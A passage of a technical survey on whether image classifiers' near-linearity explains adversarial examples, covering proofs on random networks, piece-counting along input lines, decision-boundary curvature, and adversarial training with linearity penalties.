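| Montanari and Wu, fully connected | almost any | two or more layers | no upper limit | just above 1/√d (two layers) | one gradient step |
| Daniely, convolutional | odd | any | any | 1/√c or less | no method |
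| Daniely, convolutional | ReLU | constant | channels well above a logarithm of the input size | 1/√c or less, times a log factor | no method |
| Daniely and Mehalel, convolutional | smooth | constant | channels can grow only by a limited factor per layer | 1/√d | one gradient step |

### The 2026 proof, step by step

Daniely and Mehalel study a stack of convolutions with wrap-around borders, each followed by an activation, and a final layer that adds up all the remaining units with random weights. The activation must send zero to zero and have bounded first and second derivatives. Its slopes at z and -z must also never both be close to zero. The SiLU meets all these conditions. The proof has three lemmas, each of which holds with high probability:

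```
1.  |f(x)| ≤ B                      the output is bounded
2.  |g(x)| ≥ C                      the gradient g is not small
3.  |g(y) - g(x)| ≤ C/3             for every y within 2B/C of x
```

B and C are constants that depend on the depth and the activation but not on the size of the image.

Suppose f(x) is positive. Take one step against the gradient, of length 2B/|g(x)|. By the second lemma this is at most 2B/C, so the whole step stays inside the ball where the third lemma applies. At every point on the way, the output falls at a rate of at least |g(x)| - C/3, which is at least two thirds of |g(x)|. Therefore

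```
total fall       ≥  (2B / |g(x)|) · (2/3)·|g(x)|  =  4B/3
output at end    ≤  B - 4B/3                      =  -B/3
```

and the sign has flipped. The gradient doesn't have to be exactly constant. It may change by up to a third of its guaranteed minimum length.

The first lemma follows from the scale of the weights. Each unit's input is a weighted sum whose weights have variance one over the number of terms, so the input's average square is no larger than the largest average square in the previous layer. The activation multiplies this average square by at most S², where S is the activation's steepest slope. After t layers, the average square of the output is at most S^(2t), so |f(x)| exceeds 10·S^t with probability at most 1 per cent.

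The proof of the second lemma follows a small change v through one layer. The weights of a given unit respond noticeably to v with a probability of more than 30 per cent. Independently, the unit's slope is large enough at least half the time, because its weights are equally likely to have the opposite sign, which would change its input from z to -z. On average, at least 15 per cent of units therefore pass on a fair share of v, and with many channels the actual proportion almost certainly exceeds 10 per cent. The change keeps at least a fixed fraction of its length in each layer, apart from a factor for the change in the number of channels. Averaging over random choices of v shows that the Jacobian of the convolutional part is large overall, and the random final layer is unlikely to cancel it.

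The third lemma depends on the singular values of the convolutions. Daniely and Mehalel prove that, with high probability, the singular values of each random convolution lie between two constants, however large the image is. They split the convolution by frequency, which replaces one huge matrix with many small ones. The proof of the lemma uses only the upper bound, b, which appears in three places.

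First, when x moves by R, the vector of inputs to the units in layer k moves by at most (S·b)^k·R in ℓ2 norm. Since the activation's second derivative is bounded, the vector of those units' slopes also changes by at most a constant in ℓ2 norm.

Second, b limits how much any one unit affects the output. The final layer's weights have size about 1/√N, where N is the number of units feeding into it. Bounded singular values prevent the earlier layers from concentrating these small weights on a few units. The derivative of the output with respect to any single unit is therefore at most of order 1/√N, up to a logarithmic factor.

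Third, a slope change in one layer affects the gradient at the input only after passing back through the earlier layers, and each of these can enlarge it by at most S·b. Together, for each layer,

```
change in gradient  ≤  (largest derivative for any unit, about 1/√N)
                     × (total change in slopes, a constant)
                     × (growth through earlier layers, a constant)
```

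The number of layers is constant, so the sum shrinks towards zero as the image grows, and for a large enough image it is below C/3. The network's curvature is spread over so many units that a step of constant length hardly changes the gradient.

### How far this is from a real network

The 2026 theorem excludes ReLU because the proof requires the activation's slope to change gradually, and ReLU's slope jumps at zero. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU. The theorem also limits how fast the number of channels can grow from layer to layer. Allowing it to at most double is enough for the singular-value bound, but real networks often go from three colour channels to 64 in the first layer. Every layer, including the input, must also have more channels than a large multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions, and three colour channels are too few. The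 theorem therefore describes convolutional networks in general terms but does not strictly apply to one that takes colour photographs as input.

Another problem is that, with five SiLU layers, the values of B and C from the proof allow a step about 76 million long, while an ImageNet-sized input with entries of size 1 has a length of 388. The step does not grow with the image, so it is relatively small only for extremely large images. The true distance is probably far shorter, as it was in the experiments of Bubeck and colleagues on fully connected networks.

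None of these theorems covers a fully trained network. The proofs rely on weights that are independent of one another and of the input, and training removes this independence. Montanari and Wu cite a theorem by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir about trained two-layer ReLU networks, but it requires no more than about √d training examples, where d is the input dimension. For an ImageNet-sized input, that is about 388 images.

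In 2020 Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on networks of 2 to 8 layers trained to separate even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled the images to length 28, so that |x|/√d was 1, and searched for adversarial examples by gradient descent. For most of 1,000 images they found one at a distance of a few units. This distance is of the order that the theorem predicts for random weights, but it doesn't show that the trained networks were nearly linear on the way from the image to the adversarial example. Bartlett and colleagues leave that question open.

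## How trained networks behave along lines through real images

A program can find every bend in a trained ReLU network's response along the line between an image and an adversarial example, so we can measure whether the network is nearly linear there. Cruder tests, which also work on larger networks, measure the class scores along chosen directions or the curvature of the boundary between two classes.

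### Computing a network exactly along a line

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents ExactLine, a method that divides a line segment in the input space into pieces on which the network is affine.

An affine layer turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so it adds no cuts. A ReLU layer adds one wherever a unit's input crosses zero. Along a segment from Q to R, the input of unit i changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once, at the fraction

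```
α = -Q_i / (R_i - Q_i)
```

of the way, if this lies between 0 and 1. The program cuts the segment at all these points and passes each piece to the next layer as a straight segment of its own. Max pooling adds a cut wherever the position of the largest entry changes. After the last layer, the outputs at the ends of each piece determine the output everywhere in between.

In the toy network, let x1 run from -3 to 5 while x2 stays at 1:

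```
x1       -3   -1    1    3    5
h1        0    0    2    4    6
h2        0    0    0    2    4
g1        0    0    2    2    2
g2        0    0    0    0    4
output    0    0    2    2    6
```

The first layer cuts the line at -1, where h1 switches on, and at 1, where h2 does. Between 1 and 5 the input to g2 rises from -4 to 4, crossing zero at 3, so the second layer adds a cut there. The four pieces have slopes of 0, 1, 0 and 2.

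A network with l layers of d units each has at most on the order of d^l linear pieces along a line, far fewer than the 2^(d·l) conceivable activation patterns. In practice most units never switch along a given line. ExactLine took seconds on networks with over 60,000 units, but more than an hour on large ImageNet networks because of their max-pooling layers.

An exact method can find behaviour that sampling misses. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied ExactLine to a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Along one line, it found a stretch that evenly spaced samples had missed, where the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong one and back.

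### Thousands of pieces between black and a photograph

Sotoudeh and Thakur also counted the linear pieces along the line from an all-black image to each CIFAR-10 test image, for three convolutional networks of different sizes. The average was 2,583 pieces in the smallest network, 3,579 in the middle one and 14,065 in the largest.

These lines are much longer than an adversarial perturbation. A typical CIFAR-10 image is about 30 from black in ℓ2 distance, while changing every number in the image by 8/255 moves it 1.7. If the pieces were spread evenly, such a perturbation would cross roughly 150 pieces in the smallest network and 800 in the largest.

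Sotoudeh and Thakur used these lines to compute integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction by averaging the network's gradient along the line. Because the gradient is constant on each piece, ExactLine gives the average exactly. The usual approach averages the gradient at evenly spaced points, and they counted how many points this needs to come within 5 per cent of the exact answer. Excluding images that needed more than 1,000 points, the averages for the three networks were 137, 150 and 269.

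A few hundred samples can therefore approximate thousands of pieces, so many of the slope changes must be small or cancel out. The changes are not negligible, though, since the average error was between 24 and 45 per cent with the number of samples practitioners were advised to use.

### Does this refute the linear explanation?

Sotoudeh and Thakur then tested the argument that linearity causes adversarial examples. They counted the network's linear pieces per unit of length along the line from an image to a version that FGSM had altered enough to change the network's classification. For comparison, they did the same for random perturbations of equal size.

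There were many linear pieces between an image and its adversarial version, and FGSM lines usually had more pieces than random ones. For ordinary networks on one of the two datasets tested (MNIST and CIFAR-10), the median ratio of pieces on an FGSM line to pieces on a random line was 1.36. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so about a quarter of the FGSM lines had no more pieces than a random one.

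They conclude that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false. Their conclusion is correct if the assumption is that an image and its adversarial example lie in the same linear region. But Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation", and a network's response can be almost straight along a line that crosses many region boundaries.

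Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the strict assumption is stronger than the explanation requires, so they also measured how much the gradient changed. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on every piece of the FGSM line, weighting each piece by its length. The difference averaged more than 250 per cent over all the images.

This objection is more serious, but the figure has two weaknesses. First, the explanation depends only on the gradient's component along the perturbation, and the gradient can change greatly without changing that component. For example, a gradient that goes from (1, 0) to (1, 2.5) changes by 250 per cent of its original length, but the response along the first axis is exactly linear because the first component stays at 1.

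The other weakness is that the softmax can change the gradient even when the logits are linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the starting gradient as the one used by FGSM, which is the gradient of the loss. With two classes, the loss gradient equals the gradient of the gap between the logits multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. Suppose that the logits are exactly linear and the network starts out 95 per cent sure of the right class. On the way to the class boundary, the multiplier rises from 0.05 to 0.5. Averaged over the line, the loss gradient differs from its starting value by about 340 per cent. If Sotoudeh and Thakur measured the loss gradient, a figure of 250 per cent is therefore compatible with linear logits.

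In the proofs for random weights, the gradient changes less over a step of fixed length when the image and layers are larger. If trained networks behave similarly, small networks on small images would be less linear than an ImageNet network. The 2019 results therefore rule out the strict form of the linear explanation but only cast doubt on the looser form, and only for small networks.

### ImageNet networks and the recognised object

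In an earlier paper, *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), Luo, Boix and colleagues tested larger networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG) on ImageNet. For each image x, they computed approximately the smallest perturbation v that pushed the correct class out of the network's top five, then examined that class's logit.

If a network were one linear function of its input, feeding it the perturbation alone would give

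```
f(v) = f(x + v) - f(x)
```

The two sides were unrelated, so the network is not a single linear function over the whole input space, as expected for a ReLU network. The perturbation by itself is a nearly uniform image, far from x and in a different linear region.

Luo and colleagues then tested linearity near the image. They averaged the scores at x and x + 2v and compared the result with the score at x + v. The error was orders of magnitude smaller than in the first test. As they enlarged the perturbation further, the score no longer changed at a constant rate, which they attribute to more ReLUs switching off.

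Over about twice the distance needed to fool the network, the response was much closer to a straight line than to a globally linear model. But the test is lenient. It checks only the midpoint of each line, so a curve that bends one way before that point and the other way after it could pass. It also compares the error with that of a model that fails completely.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues kept only the part of the perturbation inside a box around the object, or only the part outside it. The part inside the box lowered accuracy almost as much as the whole perturbation did. With only the part outside the box, accuracy stayed about 40 percentage points higher.

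From this they propose that a network responds linearly to small changes in the region of an object it recognises, and that it "may" respond nonlinearly elsewhere. They explicitly leave the second claim open. The masking experiment cannot settle the question, because it measures how strongly the network responds, not how linear the response is. A network can be exactly linear in every pixel and still have large weights on the object and small ones on the background. One of their two methods also concentrated its perturbations on the object, so masking the object removed most of the perturbation.

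The linear explanation also predicts that perturbations should transfer between networks, but this prediction held less well on ImageNet than on digits. Luo and colleagues found that perturbations that were at most slightly visible reduced a network's accuracy to between 10 and 20 per cent when computed for that network, but left it at 40 per cent or more when computed for a different one.

### Flat and curved directions of the decision boundary

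Another way to look for nonlinearity is to study the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes have equal logits. If both logits were affine, this boundary would be perfectly flat. Let F be the gap between the two logits, so that the boundary is where F = 0. At a point on the boundary, take a direction v of length 1 that runs along the surface. The curvature of the boundary in that direction is, apart from its sign,

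```
(second derivative of F along v) / (length of the gradient of F)
```

The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius. The second derivative is zero within a linear region of a ReLU network, so researchers either compare gradients at nearby points or use a smooth activation function.

In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundaries of two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and Network-in-Network (NiN). For each of 1,000 images, they found the nearest point on the boundary and computed the curvature there in every direction. The boundary was almost flat in the large majority of directions and curved substantially in a few.

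The decision boundary curved in largely the same directions for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected these directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary near new images curved much more along the leading ones than along random directions. The leading directions looked like small patches of stripes. Noise confined to the first 200 shared directions changed far more of LeNet's predictions than equally strong noise outside those directions.

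They also measured what fraction of a perturbation's length remains after projecting it onto those 200 directions:

| Perturbation | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The value for random noise is what we would expect from 200 directions out of 3,072, since √(200/3,072) is about 0.25. The 200 directions account for about 41 per cent of the squared length of an adversarial perturbation against LeNet, but only 1 per cent of the squared length of the difference between two photographs.

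A direction that runs along the boundary has a slope of zero in F by definition. If the curvature in that direction is also close to zero, F hardly changes. The network is therefore linear along most of the flat directions because it barely responds to them. The 2014 argument depends on a different kind of linearity, in which the slope is steep and constant.

Lines between photographs mostly follow insensitive directions, which helps to explain another result of Fawzi and colleagues. They took 1,000 pairs of inputs that CaffeNet, an ImageNet network similar to AlexNet, assigned to the same class, and for every pair they found a path between the two inputs that stayed in the class. They checked the paths by dense sampling, so they could have missed a very short exit. The paths had about ten corners on average but were only about 0.01 per cent longer than a straight line. This was true even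 if one end was random noise altered until the network labelled it a puma. The straight line can briefly leave the class. For three other ImageNet networks, a random mixture of two images from the same class stayed in that class about 80 per cent of the time.

### Fifty ways out of a class

More recent measurements confirm that the sensitive directions are a small minority, but there are more of them than an exactly linear network could have. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the shortest perturbation that changed a ResNet-50's answer. They then searched for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on. They stopped at 50 directions, and the search found that many for every image.

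An ℓ2 size of 0.25 corresponds to a typical change of just over 1/255 per input number. Perturbations of that size reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 95 to 1.9 per cent along the closest direction, and to 10.5 per cent along the tenth. At a size of 0.5, perturbations along any of the first ten directions made the network misclassify every image. The boundary also stayed close between these directions. When Paiton and colleagues tested random combinations of them, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they included more directions.

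This contradicts Szegedy and colleagues' early suspicion that adversarial examples are isolated points. It also shows that the network is not linear over these distances. In an exactly linear network with ten classes, the gaps between the correct logit and the other nine depend on at most nine directions, so an exact search would find nothing after the ninth. The approximate search used here might find a few extra directions in such a network, but 50 nearby ones are hard to explain without curvature.

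To measure the curvature, Paiton and colleagues trained networks with ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The boundary curved more along the adversarial directions than along random ones, as Fawzi and colleagues had found. Near an image, it tended to bow away from the image. It was also flatter between two test images than between an image and its adversarial example. A larger network, WideResNet-70, gave similar results.

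Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong, including one from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis that closely matches the formula in the 2018 study. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every curvature should equal 1 divided by the radius. However, the errors they report are exactly what would result if only one value per sphere were wrong, the one for the direction perpendicular to the surface. For a CIFAR-10 network, this error would add at most one false value to more than 3,000 correct ones, so it doesn't undermine the finding that most directions are flat.

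### Class scores along the curved directions

The curvature of a boundary describes the network only near that boundary, so Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, followed the logits over long distances. For each class, they averaged the second derivatives of the logit gap over many boundary points and found the directions of greatest and least average curvature. They then moved a large set of images along each direction and plotted that class's logit.

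Along a strongly curved direction, the plots had the same shape for almost every image. They were roughly symmetrical about some centre, and the score rose steadily on both sides (or fell, if the direction had the opposite curvature). A linear score would have risen on one side and fallen on the other. In one example, either adding or subtracting a faint pattern of diamond stripes made the network classify pictures of deer and other things as frogs. Along the flat directions, the scores hardly changed over a wide range. MNIST was a partial exception because its curves were not always symmetrical.

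From one image to another, the curves mostly just shifted up or down. If a is the component of the image along the direction d, this means that

```
score(x + s·d)  ≈  G(a + s) + H(the rest of x)
```

for some functions G and H. The effect of adding s·d then depends only on a, and not on anything else in the picture.

This explains universal perturbations by the way the contributions of different directions add up, rather than by linearity. For example, if G(a) = a², a step of 3 raises the score by 9.6 for an image with a = 0.1 and by 8.4 for an image with a = -0.1, so it has nearly the same effect on both. But the slope at the first image predicts a rise of only 0.6, and the slope at the second predicts a fall. A perturbation can therefore work on almost every image even though the response is far from linear.

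The same curve can also look straight over a short distance. At a = 3, a step of 0.1 raises the score by 0.61, while a straight line with the same slope would raise it by 0.60. The nearly linear responses that Luo and colleagues saw near an image and the symmetrical curves that Jetley and colleagues reported could therefore come from the same function at different scales.

### Keeping only the sensitive directions

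Jetley and colleagues next tested whether the networks use these directions to classify ordinary images. They projected each image onto a subset of the directions, which removes everything else in the image, and measured the networks' accuracy on the result. In many cases, a relatively small number of the most curved directions brought accuracy close to its normal level. The flattest directions contributed very little until the subset included almost all of them.

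Attacks also exploit the curved directions. DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class by repeatedly treating the network as linear, mostly moved images along them. Jetley and colleagues got much the same result in the projection experiment without calculating curvature, by stacking the DeepFool perturbations of many images into a matrix and using its leading singular vectors. This works because the scores tend to be steep over a wide interval in the directions where they curve most.

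They then restricted DeepFool to particular sets of directions. If a person could still recognise an image after it was projected onto the set, a small perturbation within the set could fool the network. Otherwise, the perturbation had to be large.

This suggests that a defence that simply removes sensitive directions will also remove accuracy. To test this, Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet pictures before giving them to AlexNet and then enlarged them to their original 227 pixels per side, which deletes fine detail. They computed DeepFool perturbations for the network without this step and multiplied them by different factors. The last four columns give the percentage of 2,000 images whose label changed:

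| Shrunk to (pixels per side) | Accuracy, % | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 5 | Factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (unchanged) | 57.75 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 55.80 | 32.75 | 77.25 | 94.35 | 97.65 |
| 150 | 53.50 | 35.55 | 58.35 | 89.25 | 95.65 |
| 120 | 51.75 | 36.15 | 49.80 | 82.95 | 92.90 |
| 100 | 48.10 | 41.65 | 49.25 | 74.80 | 88.30 |

Shrinking the images to 200 pixels lowers accuracy by two points and blocks two thirds of the attacks at their original size, but most of this protection disappears once the perturbations are five times as large. Even at ten times their original size, the perturbations are at most about 2 per cent as long as the image. At the original size, more labels change at 100 pixels than at 200, probably because the blurring itself changes some of them.

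An attacker who knows about the shrinking doesn't need larger perturbations. When Jetley and colleagues searched only among the directions it preserves, the attack was as effective as before.

The original perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 64, compared with about 26,800 for the images. The distance |x|/√d from the theorems on random networks is 68 for these images, where d = 154,587 is the number of input values. The trained AlexNet was therefore about as easy to fool as those theorems would suggest, although the agreement doesn't show that the cause is the same.

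Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* that boundary curvature is lower in networks whose inputs first pass through a filter that imitates how neighbouring cells in the retina smooth their signals. A ResNet-50 with this filter was 47.5 per cent accurate under a PGD attack, compared with only about 10 per cent when the images were instead compressed or reduced in colour depth. But the advantage vanished when they let gradients pass through the filter during training, which they say made the network vulnerable to attacks. As with shrinking, part of the apparent robustness may arise because the attacks do not take the filter into account.

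### By-product of structure or learned feature?

Jetley and colleagues conclude that networks learn their sensitive directions from the training data because those directions help distinguish the classes. On this view, an adversarial perturbation gives the network evidence it has learned to use but that people ignore. Ilyas and colleagues argued for a similar view in their 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

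Networks with random weights also have adversarial examples, but the perturbations that fool them look like noise. In trained networks, the sensitive directions form patterns, recur across images and carry most of the information that the network uses. Training therefore seems to determine which directions are sensitive, even if the layered structure would make an untrained network sensitive to some directions too.

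The projection experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. If a network does not respond to a direction, deleting that direction cannot change its outputs, so an accurate network must get its accuracy from the directions it does respond to. The experiment does not show that all of those directions are useful. Tanay and Griffin's overfitted classifiers responded strongly to directions in which real images hardly vary, and keeping such a direction in the projection would not reduce accuracy.

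The restricted attacks test this objection more directly. On MNIST and CIFAR images, Jetley and colleagues found that the smallest perturbations lie in subspaces that contain much of the image. If overfitting to nearly empty directions were the main cause, they should lie in subspaces that contain little of it. The measurements of Fawzi and colleagues fit this result less well, because only about 1 per cent of the squared difference between two photographs lies in the 200 most sensitive directions, less than for random noise. The two findings are compatible if networks rely on faint but informative details, such as fine stripes, because a small perturbation could then overwhelm the natural signal in those directions.

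Jetley and colleagues go further and say that any robustness gained by suppressing these directions must come with a loss of accuracy. That follows for a network whose weights stay fixed, as in the downsampling test, but not for one that is retrained, since it can learn to respond differently to the same directions. They themselves attribute the problem to how the network responds to the features, not to the features themselves.

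## Why training against perturbations makes networks more linear

Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images, makes the loss closer to linear around each image. Sotoudeh and Thakur also counted up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained this way. If linearity makes networks fragile, as the 2014 argument holds, these networks should be less linear than ordinary ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, call the finding "somewhat surprising" and conclude that linearity near an image is good for robustness. To reconcile this with the 2014 argument, we have to separate the slope of the loss from its curvature.

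### Slope and curvature

For a small perturbation v, the second-order expansion of the loss is

```
loss(x + v) ≈ loss(x) + g·v + ½ · vᵀHv
```

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. (For ReLU networks, researchers again measure H by comparing gradients at nearby points.) If the loss is linear, H is zero, but g can still have any size.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this expansion to bound the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. If the gradient points in the direction of greatest upward curvature, their upper and lower bounds agree and give

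```
distance = (s/k) · ( √(1 + 2kc/s²) - 1 )
```

Here s is the length of the gradient, k is the curvature, and c is how far the loss must rise before the answer changes. With no curvature, the distance is c/s. For c = 1, some values are:

| Slope s | Curvature k | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10.00 |

Removing the curvature doubles the distance, and reducing the slope to a tenth increases it by about a third. Doing both multiplies it by 20. A robust network therefore needs a loss that is flat at the image and stays flat, and so nearly linear, around it.

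A network's output can't be constant everywhere, because the network has to give different answers for different images. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear classifier cannot be constant around every training image and still separate the classes, whereas a network with a hidden layer can. They were right that resisting perturbations takes nonlinearity, but such a network needs to be strongly nonlinear only between images of different classes. Around each image it is linear, with a slope of zero.

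### Training on the worst perturbation

Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed perturbation:

```
minimise over the weights:
    average over images of  [ largest loss(x + v) with every |v_j| ≤ ε ]
```

Finding the largest loss exactly is impractical for a deep network, so an attack such as FGSM or PGD approximates it at each training step. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM in 2014, giving equal weight to clean and perturbed digits. With ε = 0.25, this training reduced a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. The network's average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4 per cent.

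For a linear classifier with two classes, we can write down the effect exactly. Let m be the score in favour of the correct class. FGSM lowers m by ε·‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises the average of

```
ln( 1 + e^(-(m - ε·‖w‖₁)) )
```

The classifier is exactly linear before and after training, so training can make it more robust only by shrinking its weights relative to its clean scores.

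In deep networks, adversarial training also reduces curvature. In 2018 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it further on DeepFool perturbations. The curvature of its loss around test images fell sharply. They then measured accuracy, in per cent, under perturbations of up to 4/255:

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
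| After adversarial training | 61.0 | 57.2 | 56.9 |

Attacks that took several gradient steps were far more effective against the ordinary network than attacks that took one. After adversarial training, the extra steps made little difference, as we would expect if the gradient hardly changes from one step to the next.

### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD with N steps makes training roughly N times as slow, so training on FGSM examples would be much faster. But FGSM training can fail suddenly. Within a single pass through the training images, the network loses its resistance to PGD while appearing to become more resistant to FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*.

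Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM perturbations of 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. They also measured gradient alignment, which is the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point within the allowed distance of it. A linear loss has a gradient alignment of 1. The network's fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

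FGSM steps straight to the edge of the allowed range, assuming that the loss rises all the way. A network can reduce its training loss by flattening the loss over the whole range, but also by making the loss rise at first and then fall before the point FGSM reaches. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) reports this pattern in an overfitted network trained at 8/255. The network classified most images correctly after an FGSM step of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at only 2/255.

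A single filter can cause this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. On clean images, most of that filter's units were off. Faint random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the activation pattern and therefore the gradient. Setting the filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters that were responsible.

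Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM from a random point near the image prevented the failure at 8/255, raising accuracy under PGD from 0 to 44 per cent. They thought the random start helped by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but moving every pixel to the limit of its range, as FGSM does. The network was as robust as with ordinary PGD training (50.6 against 50.5 per cent), so variety was not essential.

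They argue that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Shortening the FGSM step to 7/255 without any randomness worked about as well as the random start. At 10/255, the random start no longer prevented the collapse.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that random starts help a network recover after it has begun to overfit. Its experiment used FGSM without random starts and switched to PGD for a few batches of images whenever the network began to overfit. The network overfitted and recovered several times but ended up robust. Both explanations could be true, since a shorter step could make overfitting rarer and a better attack could reverse it.

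The loss also becomes more linear when training uses more attack steps. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) varied the number of PGD steps used to train CIFAR-10 networks without an explicit penalty on nonlinearity. With one or two steps, the loss could differ from its linear prediction by around 10 within the allowed range of perturbations, and accuracy under a strong attack was zero. With four or more, the difference was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46 per cent.

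### Penalties on nonlinearity

Several methods add such a penalty to the training loss. With g(x) as the loss gradient at x, four of them penalise

```
LLR:        largest | loss(x + v) - loss(x) - g(x)·v |  over allowed v
CURE:       | g(x + h·z) - g(x) |²
GradAlign:  1 - cosine of the angle between g(x) and g(x + n)
ELLE:       | loss((1-α)·a + α·b) - (1-α)·loss(a) - α·loss(b) |²
```

In CURE, z is a vector of length 1 in the FGSM direction and h is a fixed distance. In GradAlign, n is random noise. In ELLE, a and b are random points within the allowed distance of the image, and α is a random number between 0 and 1.

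Qin and colleagues designed LLR to penalise both |g·v| and the largest deviation from linearity, because the change in the loss is at most their sum. On ImageNet, with perturbations of 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR was 47.0 per cent accurate under attack, compared with 39.7 per cent for ordinary adversarial training. Training took 7 hours instead of 36, because LLR needed two attack steps per update instead of 30. At 16/255 the advantage disappeared, and every method was less than 8 per cent accurate under attack.

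Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced CURE and applied it to networks that had already been trained normally. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 0 to 36.3 per cent, compared with 43.7 per cent for adversarial training. A network can falsely appear robust if its gradient is useless to an attacker, so they also tested a larger network with an attack that needs no gradient. This attack did less damage than PGD, which suggests that the robustness was real.

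GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion added to FGSM training, prevented catastrophic overfitting even at 32/255. But it makes training take about three times as long, because updating the weights requires differentiating a gradient. *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this step with ELLE, which needs only three values of the loss. If the loss is linear, its value at a point between a and b is the matching weighted average of its values at a and b. For a smooth loss, the value at the midpoint differs from the average by about one eighth of the second derivative times the squared distance between a and b.

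A variant, ELLE-A, applies the full penalty only when this gap is unusually large, then gradually reduces it. The 2024 comparison on CIFAR-10 used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and gives accuracy in per cent:

| Training method | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LLR | 42.18 | 16.92 |
| CURE | 43.60 | 18.25 |
| GradAlign | 44.66 | 17.46 |
| ELLE | 42.78 | 18.28 |
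| ELLE-A | 44.32 | 18.03 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.95 | 24.77 |

ELLE took less than half the training time of the other three penalties. All the penalties came close to PGD training at 8/255, but none did at 16/255.

SORA, from Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the attack instead of penalising the network. Let r be the slope of the loss at the end of the attack step divided by the slope at the start, both measured along the step. For perturbations of up to 8/255, the next step size is

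```
0.02 / (1 - r),   but at most 16/255
```

If the loss is linear, r is 1 and the attack uses the largest step. If the slope halves along the way, the step shrinks to about 10/255. The attack then moves each input number by a random fraction of the step. SORA adds almost no computation, because training already computes both gradients.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest step size almost throughout training. Its adaptive step size mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where removing it reduced accuracy under PGD from 45.6 to 17.2 per cent. Under AutoAttack, SORA reached 35.5 per cent on these images, compared with 1.9 per cent for N-FGSM, which relies on stronger random noise and was run with its published settings.

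### Straighter paths through a video

Adversarial training also affects how a network represents a changing scene. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) fed videos to image classifiers and recorded one layer's outputs for each frame. These outputs trace a path, and its curvature is the average angle it turns from one frame to the next.

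All the adversarially trained classifiers had straighter paths than their ordinary counterparts, and most had straighter paths than the raw pixels. This was true of both convolutional networks and transformers. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 also gave steadier class probabilities from frame to frame. The effect did not extend to networks that label every pixel or predict the next frame, or to classifiers built to withstand other kinds of image corruption.

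Local linearity alone doesn't explain the straighter paths, because the path is already curved in pixel space. A linear map can straighten it, but only by shrinking the directions in which it zigzags. For example, the path (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) turns by 90 degrees. Shrinking the second coordinate to a tenth reduces the turn to about 11 degrees. The paths could therefore be straighter because the network is less sensitive to certain directions, because it bends paths less, or both.

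### Does linearity cause the robustness?

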